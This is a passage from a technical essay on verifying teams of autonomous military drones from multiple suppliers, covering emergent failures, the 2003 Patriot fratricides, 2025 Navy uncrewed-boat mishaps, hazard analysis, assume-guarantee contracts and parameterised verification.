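Outdated data can also make a correct rule fail. Two drones flying towards each other, each at 10 metres per second, close the distance at 20 metres per second. If each receives the other's position by radio $\tau$ seconds late, they start to turn when they are actually $8-20\tau$ metres apart. A delay of 0.15 seconds uses up the whole margin between 8 metres and 5, even for drones that could turn instantly. A supplier testing with its own radio link, which has a delay of 0.05 seconds, would have seen them start to turn at 7 metres and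 accepted the result.

The delay may come from competition for a shared resource. Suppose the radio channel can carry 300 position reports a second and each drone sends ten. A supplier that tests five drones uses a sixth of the channel. Thirty drones fill it, and with forty, at least a quarter of the reports get lost or arrive late.

Adaptation looks like the cure here, but it can make matters worse. Let each drone monitor the total traffic and correct its own sending rate by a fraction $k$ of the excess $e$ over the target. With $N$ drones all correcting at once, the excess after one step is

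$$e' = (1-Nk)\,e,$$

which shrinks only if $k$ lies between 0 and $2/N$. With $k=0.3$, five drones halve the error at each step. Thirty drones multiply it by eight and reverse its sign, so the channel swings between congestion and near silence, and during the silence everybody's positions go stale. The rule is the same in both teams, and a supplier that tested it on five drones would have found it stable.

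People add their own decision loops. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a person and a machine that each observe, orient, decide and act, possibly at very different speeds, and locates many failures where one loop feeds the other. Suppose the drone team replans every ten seconds and its operator needs forty seconds to understand a plan. By the time she approves one, the team has replaced it four times. The planner and the operator each work properly, but no one has decided whether the approval process should pause replanning.

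Larwood and colleagues' method begins with a diagram of what the person and the machine each do, and identifies every point where one observes the result of the other's action. At each point, the analyst asks how the machine's output could go wrong, for example by being inaccurate or by changing sharply when the input changes slightly. The analyst also asks whether the person might use the output in ways the designer never intended, or stop using it. Finally, the analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In the worked example, a fictional airport tool recommends a new landing order that the controller cannot understand in time. She may ignore the tool from then on or follow it blindly, and the two responses need different remedies. Larwood and colleagues also note that two unstable steps in a row may amplify a disturbance, whereas a step that ignores small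 changes damps it. They report no trial on a real system, so it is unknown how many failures the method would catch.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. Ten days later another Patriot missile brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Patriot is an air defence system that tracks objects by radar and uses a computer to classify them by how they fly. It applied fixed rules, so it was automated but not adaptive.

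In May 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Its criteria were broad enough to cover the many such missiles in the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the threat from Iraq. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic challenge, probably because its identification equipment had failed without its crew knowing. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that might have served as a backup. Much of its communications equipment was still in transit, so the battery's crew lacked the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and had been trained to react quickly and to trust the system.

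Only the identification equipment clearly failed as a component. The classification software did what its programmers wrote, and the crew followed their training. So the loss was not purely emergent by the definition above, but the equipment failure doesn't explain it on its own either, because a tighter rule or a working link to headquarters might well have saved the aircraft. The division of work was also nearly circular, because the crew relied on the computer's classification, while broad classification criteria are only safe if somebody checks the result.

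In January 2005, a US Defense Science Board task force reported on Patriot's performance. It criticised the poor performance of the identification equipment, the failure to combine data from different sensors, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks. In 2003, there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft in the sky. The task force estimated that, with about 41,000 sorties and 60 Patriot fire units, a Patriot could have observed a friendly aircraft millions of times. At that rate, an error that occurs once in a million observations is enough to cause several losses, yet no acceptance test of a single battery would have been likely to reveal it.

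### The uncrewed boats of 2025

The US Navy had three publicised mishaps with uncrewed boats in 2025, and much less is known about their causes. In the first, in May, the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats when the boats rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a November Wall Street Journal article excerpted in the Law in Action blog post *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* Crews spent the night towing them to shore. The boats relied on Lattice, autonomy software from Anduril. Four sailors warned of safety violations and potential loss of life in a follow-up report, while the Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

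Chomsky summarises Anduril's reply in a trade-press article, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company acknowledged a case, apparently the same one, in which several uncrewed boats had to be towed back to shore because of a software fault, and said the fault was fixed before testing resumed. In Chomsky's paraphrase, the company also said that large integration events bring together systems built on different assumptions and are the right place for problems to surface. That is a fair defence of the exercise, but in making it the company also concedes that earlier tests of the separate products had not revealed this problem.

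On 23 June a boat under tow in Channel Islands Harbor, California, suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it. The Navy said a preliminary investigation had found that an "inadvertent command" started the engine, according to a statement quoted in DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not say whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction, but The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes it to a human participant.

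The collision happened in July during a test off California, and Reuters disclosed it on 20 August with video. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another ran into its side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival suppliers, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. Judging by the footage, The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as Saronic's Corsair and the other as BlackSea's Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC).

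Reuters' account of the cause relies on one anonymous person with direct knowledge, who blamed both the June and July incidents on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment. Two other sources told Reuters that the Pentagon had since paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind its product, and the pause does not establish that its software was at fault.

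The reports establish that boats stalled and that boats from different suppliers collided, but showing that the collision was emergent would take the specifications of both boats and a record of what each one did. The May incident does suggest one way an emergent collision could happen. Idling is a sensible response for a lone boat that receives commands it cannot accept, but in a group moving at speed, an idling boat is an obstacle to the others. A drone that hovers when it loses its radio link poses the same problem for the search team.

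None of this kept the boats out of service. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that, a year later, US forces used three Corsairs to strike a naval base in Iran and the GARC took part in sinking a retired warship off Hawaii.

### Neither fixed requirements nor a known configuration

According to Military Times, Sarah Weinstein, who commands the Navy unit behind that exercise, said in June 2026 that the GARC was designed for a limited set of tasks and that her people had adapted it for escort, surveillance and intelligence. Users commonly repurpose good equipment this way, but it complicates verification because the list of requirements falls out of date.

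Honour (2013), in *Verification and Validation Issues in Systems of Systems*, argues that proving anything about a system requires a standard to judge it against and a known configuration to examine, and that a system-of-systems often has neither. Its owners disagree about what would count as complete or correct. Typically no contract covers the whole, and each component's testers have no duty to look beyond their own product. His example is the US Army's Future Combat Systems, which tried to derive firm requirements for every part from requirements for the whole. Over six years of work, the expected date of first deployment slipped by seven years. The whole programme was under a single Army management, so the lack of an owner cannot have been the only problem. Honour blames an environment and needs that changed faster than the developers could manage.

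Honour considers validation more promising, because testers can repeat it as users' needs change. Organisers can observe the whole system-of-systems during each component's operational tests, which provide experienced operators and realistic conditions but little control and no sure record of what happened. They can also instrument it in service, which Honour says is often the only way to discover emergent behaviour. His example of success is an international effort to pool data from Earth observation systems, which had made significant progress after a decade. Incompatible satellite archives can be fixed by correcting a file, but an army may discover an incompatibility between drones in service through a collision. For the separation claim, continuous validation is therefore a supplement at best.

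### Whether safety can be composed

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that safety is an emergent property. Engineers cannot tell whether a valve is safe by examining it alone, because that depends on the plant around it. A system can also be unsafe even when its parts are reliable. In the most probable account of how NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999, the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, and it shut off the engines. The legs and the software each behaved as designed. Leveson concludes that engineers must start from the accidents they want to prevent, analyse the whole system, and derive from it the constraints that each part has to meet.

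Regulators certify an airliner as a whole, so a software component that has passed in one aircraft gets little credit in the next. In *Modular Certification* (2002), John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, proposed conditions under which it could get that credit. Partitioning must ensure that components affect each other only through known interfaces. Each component also needs assumptions about its neighbours and guarantees to them (discussed in the next section), with separate versions for normal and abnormal operation. Engineers must verify that the component performs its own function safely, that its guarantees are true, and that its failures stay within stated limits so that they do not make its neighbours fail.

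Rushby and Leveson disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rushby does not believe that safe parts automatically make a safe whole, and his *Composing Safe Systems* (2011) traces failures in systems built from components mainly to unintended or incorrect interactions. Leveson also wants constraints on components. They differ over whether engineers can ever identify every interaction. Rushby would design the system so that few interactions are possible. That is feasible inside an aircraft computer, where an operating system can stop one program from using memory or processor time that belongs to another. It is harder with drones, because they share air, light and radio spectrum, and access to those is not controlled as strictly.

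The army could imitate partitioning by giving each drone its own block of air, with 5-metre gaps between blocks. Showing that each drone stays in its block would then be enough to show that the drones stay apart. In a team of a hundred, each drone could be allowed to fail in one mission in 100,000, whereas each pair was previously allowed to fail in only one in five million. After an update, only the supplier responsible for it would have to repeat its tests. Rushby's approach predicts this, and for separation the prediction seems right as long as the drones have accurate positions. A false satellite signal that shifts every drone's position equally leaves the distances between them unchanged, but one that reaches only half the team can push drones into their neighbours' blocks while each reports that it is in its own block.

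The search claim is harder, because when drones are lost the survivors must take over their blocks. Boundaries that move during the mission bring back the interactions that fixed blocks removed, and Leveson's approach predicts that the dangerous cases will lie in those interactions. It also predicts that an update that meets every written guarantee could still require reassessing the whole system, for instance if a new release makes one type of drone slower to leave a block. Rushby could rightly answer that the guarantees should have included the time needed to leave, but someone has to recognise that this time matters before it can be included.

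### Looking for hazards between the parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is Leveson's procedure for thinking of it. Analysts name the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, here two drones less than 5 metres apart. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, with the human commander as one of the controllers. Then they take each command and ask in which of four ways it could be unsafe. For the planner's command to take over a lost drone's block, the answers might be these:

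| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The block stays empty and the ground below goes unsearched |
| The planner gives it when it creates a hazard | The "lost" drone has only lost its radio link and is still flying in the block |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The new drone enters before the old one has left |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A drone goes on searching a block that the planner has since given to another |

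Finally, the analysts work out how each case could arise. The silent drone is a useful case to have found because only a radio link needs to fail, and the supplier may even have specified that the drone should keep searching without one. The remedy might be a rule that a drone without a link lands at once, or that the planner waits until the drone's battery must be empty. The second rule would take more time than the search claim allows.

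Leveson reports that an analysis of this kind on the US ballistic missile defence system found so many ways an interceptor could be launched inadvertently that deployment and testing were delayed for six months. In many of them, every component was operating as intended. She is describing her own method, but few of the alternatives have evidence from a real defence system-of-systems. STPA also handles large numbers of systems well, because thirty drones of one type need only one place in the diagram. It handles updates less well, because a release can change a controller's model of the others without changing the diagram. The procedure also does not show analysts when they have found everything.

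In *Supporting systems of systems hazard analysis using multi-agent simulation* (2013), Alexander and Kelly of the University of York automate part of the search for hazards. They object that traditional hazard analysis relies on static models of how components interact, and struggles with several things going wrong at once. Their method starts from architecture models in the British Ministry of Defence's format and turns each component into a simulated agent. Engineers list the ways each agent might deviate from its intended behaviour, and the computer simulates missions with different combinations of deviations. A learning program then searches the logs for combinations that precede accidents, and analysts trace how those accidents came about. From one case study, they concluded that the method could reveal hazards that are hard to find by traditional means.

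The number of combinations limits this approach too. Thirty drones with five possible deviations each give 150 single deviations, about 11,000 pairs and 550,000 triples. Alexander and Kelly therefore leave out combinations they estimate to be too improbable. For the drone team, that estimate would have to allow for shared faults, because if three suppliers bought the same faulty map, three drones could go off course together.

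## Contracts between components

The two drones climbed into each other because of an assumption that neither supplier had written down. A contract records what a component assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. Compositional verification with contracts takes four steps. Engineers write a contract for each component, then verify each component alone against its contract. They check that every assumption is supported by another component's guarantee or by evidence about the environment. Finally, they derive the claim about the whole system from the guarantees, without re-examining any component's internals.

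### Seven checks for the separation claim

The army can apply this to the search team by adding an allocator, a program that assigns each drone a corridor to fly along.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Allocator | It knows which corridors are occupied | The centre lines of corridors in use are at least 12 metres apart and have no bend tighter than 20 metres in radius |
| Drone of any type | Its position signal is accurate to 1 metre, the wind stays below 10 metres per second, and its corridor has no bend tighter than 20 metres in radius | It stays within 3 metres of its centre line |

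The allocator's guarantee supports the drones' assumption about bends. No component can guarantee the wind or the position signal, so the army needs separate evidence about those.

Let $q_i$ be the point on its centre line that is nearest to drone $i$. The distance between two drones is at least the distance between these points, minus the distance that each drone has strayed:

$$\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert \;\ge\; \lVert q_i-q_j\rVert-\lVert p_i-q_i\rVert-\lVert p_j-q_j\rVert \;\ge\; 12-3-3 \;=\; 6\ \text{m}.$$

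This meets the 5-metre rule with a metre to spare, and nobody had to test drones in pairs. Six drone types and the allocator need seven checks in total, whereas thirty drones form 435 pairs of 21 kinds. If each type has three software versions, 19 checks replace tests of 729 version combinations, and a new release adds one check. Another drone of a known type adds none, provided that the allocator's check covers the larger team. The number of checks grows slowly with types and changes, but each check may still take a lot of work because of the error budget.

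The allocator's guarantee is harder to keep because drones change corridors during the mission. A drone that takes over a lost neighbour's strip may have to cross corridors that others are using. The allocator must treat the crossing route as another corridor and keep it 12 metres from the rest, perhaps by sending the drone above them.

Contracts can support the search claim too. Suppose each drone guarantees to search 1/600 of the area per minute and to transmit its findings every minute. If six of thirty drones are lost, the other 24 search 4 per cent of the area per minute and need 22.5 minutes to cover 90 per cent. At most a minute's findings are lost with each drone, or 1 per cent of the area for all six, which the remaining drones can search again in 15 seconds. That leaves the allocator about seven minutes to move drones between strips.

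### The general rule

The simplest assume-guarantee rule concerns two components, $M_1$ and $M_2$, and a property $P$ that they should have together. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair*, a 2022 paper on automating such proofs, describes a rule that one can write as

$$\frac{M_1 \parallel A \models P \qquad\quad M_2 \sqsubseteq A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P}.$$

If $M_1$ has property $P$ when it runs alongside anything that behaves as $A$ allows, and $M_2$ always behaves as $A$ allows, then $M_1$ and $M_2$ running together have $P$. If $M_1$ is a single drone, $M_2$ is the rest of the team, and $A$ might say only that no other drone enters its corridor. Using $A$ simplifies the check because it leaves out everything about the other drones that doesn't matter to $P$. A program can sometimes find a suitable $A$ by starting with a candidate and correcting it whenever a check fails.

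For larger systems, *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) treats assumptions $A$ and guarantees $G$ as sets of behaviours. The set $G$ includes every behaviour in which the assumption fails, since the component then owes nothing. One contract refines another if it assumes no more and guarantees no less:

$$(A_2,G_2)\preceq(A_1,G_1)\quad\text{if}\quad A_2\supseteq A_1\ \text{ and }\ G_2\subseteq G_1.$$

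Refinement determines how much the army must recheck after an update. A release that keeps a drone within 2 metres of its centre line in winds of up to 12 metres per second refines the old contract, so the 6-metre result still holds. If the release achieves 2 metres only in winds below 8 metres per second, it doesn't refine the contract, although it is more accurate on calm days. The army must then find out whether it can accept the stronger assumption that winds will stay below 8 metres per second.

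Contracts $(A_l,G_l)$ for several components also combine into one contract for the whole:

$$G=\bigcap_l G_l,\qquad A=\Bigl(\bigcap_l A_l\Bigr)\cup\Bigl(\mathbb{M}\setminus\bigcap_l G_l\Bigr),$$

where $\mathbb{M}$ is the set of all possible behaviours. The whole guarantees everything that its components guarantee. It assumes that, whenever all the guarantees hold, all the components' assumptions hold as well. The drone team's guarantees take care of the bends, which leaves the wind, the position signal and the allocator's knowledge of occupied corridors.

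### Assumptions that depend on each other

Each drone's contract in the table also needs to assume that no neighbour comes close enough to make it dodge. In the earlier example, each drone turned away when another came within 8 metres, but drones that keep to their corridors can come within 6 metres of each other. They would then set off each other's avoidance rule and might leave their corridors. The army can meet the new assumption by spacing the corridors 14 metres apart or by making the drones react only below 6 metres.

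This makes the reasoning circular. Drones 1 and 2 each stay in their corridor if the other does, but both can leave at once without breaking either contract, so the contracts don't guarantee that either stays. *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System* (Backes, Cofer and colleagues, 2015) describes the same problem with two components that feed each other numbers. Each guarantees positive outputs if its inputs are positive, but nothing establishes that any number in the loop is positive.

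Induction over time solves the problem. Let $S_i(t)$ mean that drone $i$ is in its corridor at time step $t$. Engineers show that all drones start in their corridors, and that each drone stays in its corridor for one more step if everybody has done so until then:

$$S_1(0)\wedge S_2(0),\qquad S_1(t-1)\wedge S_2(t-1)\;\Rightarrow\; S_1(t)\wedge S_2(t).$$

Both drones are therefore in their corridors at every step. The extra condition is that each guarantee depends only on what the others did earlier. This is realistic if the steps are short, because a drone takes time to react to its neighbour. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses related contracts, in which a component may rely on its assumption and must keep its guarantee at every time step.

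Induction of this kind establishes that something bad never happens, but not that something good eventually will. If two drones each guarantee to move on once the other has moved, both can keep their contracts by never moving. A guarantee with a deadline, such as moving within 20 seconds whatever the other does, removes the deadlock.

Drones must sometimes choose their actions at the same moment. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses circular contracts for agents that learn by trial and error. The method gives each agent a set of permitted actions in the current situation and considers every combination of choices from those sets. For example, two drones meeting head-on could each climb or descend, and they are in danger if both do the same. If one may only climb and the other may only descend, the only remaining combination is safe,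 and neither drone needs to consult the other.

### When the position signal is jammed

If an enemy jams the satellite signals the drones use to work out their position, the same assumption fails for every drone at once. The contracts then put no limit on where the drones fly, and the 6-metre result no longer holds for any pair, even though no supplier has broken its contract.

If each drone now drifts by up to 10 centimetres per second, two neighbours 6 metres apart can break the 5-metre rule after five seconds and collide after thirty.

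The army can add a contract for this abnormal case. A drone might guarantee to land immediately when it loses the signal, drifting no faster than 10 centimetres per second as it descends. Landing from 40 metres at 1 metre per second takes 40 seconds. If corridors were 20 metres apart, neighbouring drones would stay at least 14 metres apart until the jamming began, and could then drift for 45 seconds before breaking the 5-metre rule. That leaves five seconds for a monitor to detect the bad signal. But only 12 corridors fit where 20 did before, which slows the search even when there is no jamming.

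### Contracts inside one aircraft

Engineers have tested contracts most thoroughly on the software inside single aircraft. Backes and colleagues, at the avionics company Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota, used a tool called AGREE (Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment). An engineer attaches contracts to a model of the system's architecture, and AGREE translates them for a model checker, a program that searches for any sequence of steps that would break a claim. To avoid circular reasoning, AGREE puts the components in a fixed order. When it checks a component's assumptions, it can use every component's guarantees from previous time steps, but for the current step it can use only those of components earlier in the order. According to *ReLIC* (2021), which proposes another method, AGREE needs $N+1$ checks for $N$ components, the last of which derives the claim about the whole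 system.

The 2015 trial concerned a flight control system that NASA had designed for a simulated airliner, with four computers that check each other. On a laptop, Backes and colleagues proved the contract for the whole system in 7 seconds and the contract that all four computers share in 115 seconds. The work also exposed mistakes in the requirements. One requirement set an output to 0 if an actuator command had failed, and another set it to 1 if a data link had failed, so no program could obey both when both failures occurred. Neither the people who wrote the requirements nor the engineers who turned them into formulas had noticed the conflict.

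Some requirements were hard to formalise. One required pilots to judge the aircraft's handling acceptable after two failures, which a model checker cannot assess. The team instead proved precise conditions that are necessary for good handling but not sufficient, such as a limit on the average signal to each actuator. Other requirements are easier to formalise. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Verification and Validation of Autonomous Systems* (2016) reports applying formal patterns to 90 per cent of the requirements for AutoGCAS, which automatically steers fighter jets away from the ground.

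*From Design Contracts to Component Requirements Verification* (2016) points out that engineers must verify the lowest-level components outside AGREE. If they rely on tests and code reviews that miss an error, AGREE may produce a valid proof of a false conclusion.

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, gave the approach a tougher test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS). Researchers developed their tools on an open-source quadcopter, and Boeing specialists then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). Contracts were one of several tools, according to *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* by Cofer, Gacek and colleagues. The team used AGREE to verify, among other things, that the helicopter acts on a message only if the ground station has the necessary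 authority. The mission computer ran seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers had proved mathematically that it keeps programs from interfering with each other. Another tool generated the installed software from the same model that AGREE had checked.

A red team of professional attackers tested both aircraft before and after the changes, with full access to the designs and source code. At the start they compromised the quadcopter easily and the helicopter within an hour. Later they also attacked from compromised software on board. In flight tests, one attack used a rogue USB device to try to disable the helicopter's camera, and another used doctored camera software to try to change the helicopter's route. Both attacks failed against the final version, and the red team found no exploitable vulnerability in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft.

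In August 2021, DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter, and they failed too, according to Gernot Heiser (2021) of the seL4 project. The earlier attackers' failure is better evidence than most new methods have, because they had succeeded against the original software. But failing to find a vulnerability doesn't prove that there are none. The test also covered only one aircraft's resistance to intrusion, so it doesn't show whether several aircraft keep apart. Cofer and colleagues excluded jamming from their guarantees because nobody can control who transmits on a radio frequency. Instead, they required the aircraft to switch to a preset behaviour when its link fails.

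A follow-up DARPA programme, Cyber Assured Systems Engineering, aimed to make the HACMS approach "repeatable, scalable, more incremental" (Cofer, 2022, presentation). *Cyber Assured Systems Engineering at Scale* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2022) presents the programme's worked example, a surveillance drone with an old route planner that nobody wanted to rewrite. The engineers isolated the planner and put filters around it. Each filter's contract guarantees that the filter passes on only well-formed messages. The contract assumes nothing about incoming messages, so an enemy cannot defeat it by breaking an assumption. DARPA (2025) says that the HACMS tools are publicly available and that parts of the US government and industry have adopted them.

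### From one aircraft to a team

The Air Force Research Laboratory funded a project on contracts for systems-of-systems from 2014 to 2016. In *Model-Based Compositional Reasoning for Complex Systems of Systems (SoS)*, Aiello, Rodes and colleagues (2016) limited the project to systems-of-systems with a central authority over the whole, such as the drone team. They wrote that compositional reasoning requires components to keep their guarantees under the stated assumptions, and requires those assumptions to cover everything the guarantees depend on. They considered the second condition a common weakness, because engineers leave many assumptions about the environment unstated.

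Aiello and colleagues addressed this by recording what each number at an interface means in the physical world, including its unit, range and expected error, in a form that software can check. An ordinary interface might list "velocity" as a decimal number and leave its unit to the manual. Such details could change the result in the corridor example. If a drone's guarantee of 3 metres refers to its estimated position, and the estimate can be wrong by 1 metre, the drone may stray 4 metres. Two such drones in neighbouring corridors could come within $12-4-4=4$ metres of each other, which would break the 5-metre rule.

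The project tried the method only on a hypothetical cooling system and the sensors of a hypothetical small drone, not on a team. The researchers said that they could not fully evaluate the technology with these examples, partly because they lacked experience of modular design. They also warned that modularity makes a high-performance controller less effective, because a simple interface hides the detailed knowledge of the aircraft that the controller needs. The wider corridors described above similarly make the search less effective.

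Recent work has come closer to real teams, mostly by isolating their software. *Integration of seL4 in a Flight Vehicle Mission System* (Cofer, 2025) reports that Collins Aerospace ran its software for coordinating several drones on seL4 without modifying it. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included the real computing hardware, and behaved as it had in an earlier flight demonstration. Two of its applications didn't fit on the available processor core and ran elsewhere in the simulation. The trial shows that engineers can isolate team software on each drone, but it didn't verify the team's behaviour.

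*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers combined several methods on a spacecraft arm that grasps debris. They modelled its architecture, wrote 20 requirements in restricted English with a precise meaning, proved properties of its software and monitored the arm as it ran. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that appeared satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. This matters for the second step in using contracts, verifying each component alone, because a proof about a model may not hold for the machine.

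### Learned components and contracts with probabilities

A drone's camera may use a neural network to recognise other drones. Nobody can write a formula that defines which patterns of pixels show a drone, so engineers have no exact specification to verify the network against.

*ScenicProver* (2025) lets contracts refer to the true positions of objects in a scene instead of to pixels. A contract could then require the camera to report any drone within 20 metres. Since no network will always succeed, ScenicProver also defines the probability of satisfying a contract as the share of runs in which either the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. A drone whose contract assumes a perfect signal, but which gets one in only 1 per cent of missions, would therefore satisfy the contract at least 99 per cent of the time, even if it strayed in every mission.

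The army must therefore account for the assumptions separately. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the assumptions hold during a mission and a given drone strays too far all the same, and let $\varepsilon_a$ be the corresponding figure for the allocator. Then

$$P(\text{separation fails}) \;\le\; P(\text{an assumption about the environment fails}) + \varepsilon_a + N\varepsilon.$$

With thirty drones, $\varepsilon = 1/100{,}000$ and $\varepsilon_a = 1/10{,}000$, the drones and the allocator together contribute 0.0004 to the bound, well below a limit of 0.001. The bound holds even if the failures are not independent. But if the position signal fails in one mission in fifty, the bound rises to 0.0204, and more reliable drones can hardly reduce it. If an enemy decides when to jam the signal, there is also no stable probability to put into the formula.

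DARPA is seeking a more fundamental solution through CLARA, a research programme on combining machine learning with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions by explicit logical rules. It invited proposals in February 2026. According to its *CLARA* web page, DARPA expects the approach to scale even to complex systems-of-systems. Part of the plan is to exploit structure. Presenting the programme, Grosof (2026) notes that a probability distribution over 600 yes-or-no statements generally needs $2^{600}$ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 independent clusters of ten, $60\times2^{10}$ numbers are enough, or about 61,000. As with contracts, the saving is justified only if the clusters really don't affect each other.

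So far, CLARA is only a set of aims. Its first phase, planned to last 15 months, requires each team to combine at least one kind of machine learning with one kind of reasoning. The combined system must be fully verifiable and make no more errors than the best existing systems. In the second phase, the minimum rises to three kinds. These minimums refer to techniques inside a piece of software, so even complete success would not show that the method works for thirty drones.

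### Suppliers, interfaces and secrets

Contracts suit an army that cannot see its suppliers' code. Backes and colleagues intended them as specifications from which suppliers could develop components in parallel. But a supplier may not want to disclose its assumptions, because they reveal the wind or signal error at which its drone stops working properly. It could protect itself by stating an unrealistic assumption, such as a position signal accurate to a centimetre. The army would discover this when it looked for evidence that the assumption holds, but that search would not reveal an assumption the supplier had left out.

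A supplier may also fail to keep its guarantee. If one of six suppliers provides five of thirty drones and they all stray too far, the 6-metre result fails for up to 135 of the 435 pairs. The army can test the guarantee itself, but this takes many flights. It can also check that a machine is running the approved software. The surveillance drone described by Cofer and colleagues checks its ground station this way, accepting commands only after the station sends measurements of its software. This check detects software that has been secretly replaced, but not a fault in the approved version.

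Open architectures offer a partial answer by fixing the interfaces between components. The Pentagon's version is the Modular Open Systems Approach. Cofer says the Collins software follows it, with standard interfaces meant to work with any vendor's products and to allow upgrades with few changes. This is the supplier's own description, and it does not measure how much checking the interfaces save. Open interfaces let the army write a single contract that applies to every supplier of a component and test each product from the outside. But a standard that covers only message formats would not have prevented the two drones from climbing into each other. To help keep drones apart, a standard must also specify behaviour, such as the 3-metre limit and the response to a lost signal.

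Secrecy is harder to guarantee one component at a time. Suppose drone A must report one digit of its commander's map position without revealing it to eavesdroppers. It adds a random digit and transmits the last digit of the sum. Drone B uses the same random digit as a public message label. If the secret is 7 and the random digit is 5, A transmits 2 and B transmits 5. Anyone who hears both can subtract 5 from 2, modulo 10, to recover the 7, even though each drone keeps the secret when tested alone.

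The usual form of contract cannot express a secrecy requirement, because it classifies each behaviour separately as allowed or forbidden, while secrecy depends on whether an eavesdropper could tell two behaviours apart. Engineers therefore have to analyse what the components reveal together, or cut the channels between them, as seL4 does for programs on one computer. Drones that share open radio channels have no equivalent barrier.

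### When adaptation changes a guarantee

Replanning fits well with contracts, because the allocator can move corridors as often as necessary while keeping them 12 metres apart. Learning in the field is more dangerous. A drone that learns to save battery power by cutting corners on its route may start to stray 4 metres. It still keeps 5 metres away from an unchanged neighbour, which just satisfies the rule, so tests with one altered drone would reveal no violation. If the neighbour learns to do the same, the distance can fall to 4 metres, which violates it.

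One response is to let the drone adapt how it flies while keeping its guarantees fixed. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses shields to restrict each learning agent to actions that its contract permits. A drone could then learn any route within 3 metres of its centre line without invalidating its neighbours' contracts. The shield itself must not learn, and it needs an accurate position to enforce the limit, so jamming defeats it as well.

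Software updates raise the same problem for suppliers. A supplier can show that a release refines the old contract, but each release needs a new proof or new tests. In *Towards Resilient Systems in an Increasingly Hostile World*, a DARPA presentation, Fisher (2025) quotes Byron Cook of Amazon Web Services as saying that proofs need to evolve automatically along with the software. She gives the example of PROVERS, the programme behind the Collins trial, which aims to build proof tools that ordinary software developers can use. If it succeeds, a weekly release could arrive with new evidence for its contract. Until then, the army must either delay each update or fly with a guarantee that has not been checked for the installed version.

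## Guarantees that hold for any number of agents

With contracts, the army can add a drone of a known type without a new check, but only if the allocator's guarantee holds for the larger team. Testers cannot try every team size, but engineers can use parameterised verification, which treats the number of agents as an unknown, to prove a claim for all sizes at once. They describe one drone by a template, a simple program with a fixed set of states, and write $S(n)$ for the team of $n$ copies. They must then show that the claim holds in $S(1)$, $S(2)$, $S(3)$ and so on.

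### One token and one landing pad

Suppose the drones recharge on a single landing pad, and two that land together will collide. The engineers create one digital token and set three rules. A drone may land only while it holds the token. It keeps the token until it has left the pad. It can then send the token to another drone by radio, and no longer holds it once it has sent it.

Let $h$ be the number of drones that hold the token and $m$ the number of token messages still on their way. The proof uses an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that every possible step preserves:

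$$h+m=1.$$

At the start, one drone holds the token and no message is in transit. Sending the token lowers $h$ by one and raises $m$ by one, and receiving it does the reverse. Searching, landing and taking off change neither number. So $h + m$ is always 1, which means $h$ never exceeds 1 and at most one drone is ever on the pad. The proof doesn't depend on $N$, so it holds for five drones or 5,000. It also holds if a drone joins during the mission, provided it arrives without a token.

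If the drone holding the token crashes, $h+m$ drops to 0. Two drones still cannot land together, but none of the remaining drones can land at all. The team could issue a new token, but this is safe only if the old one is gone, and a drone that has only lost its radio link still holds it.

The proof is correct for the steps it considers, but it leaves out message duplication, which can break the guarantee. Many radios resend a message when no acknowledgement arrives. Suppose drone A passes the token to B, the acknowledgement gets lost, and A's radio sends a second copy, which is delayed. B receives the first copy, uses the pad and passes the token back to A. When the second copy then reaches B, both drones hold a token, $h+m=2$, and both may land.

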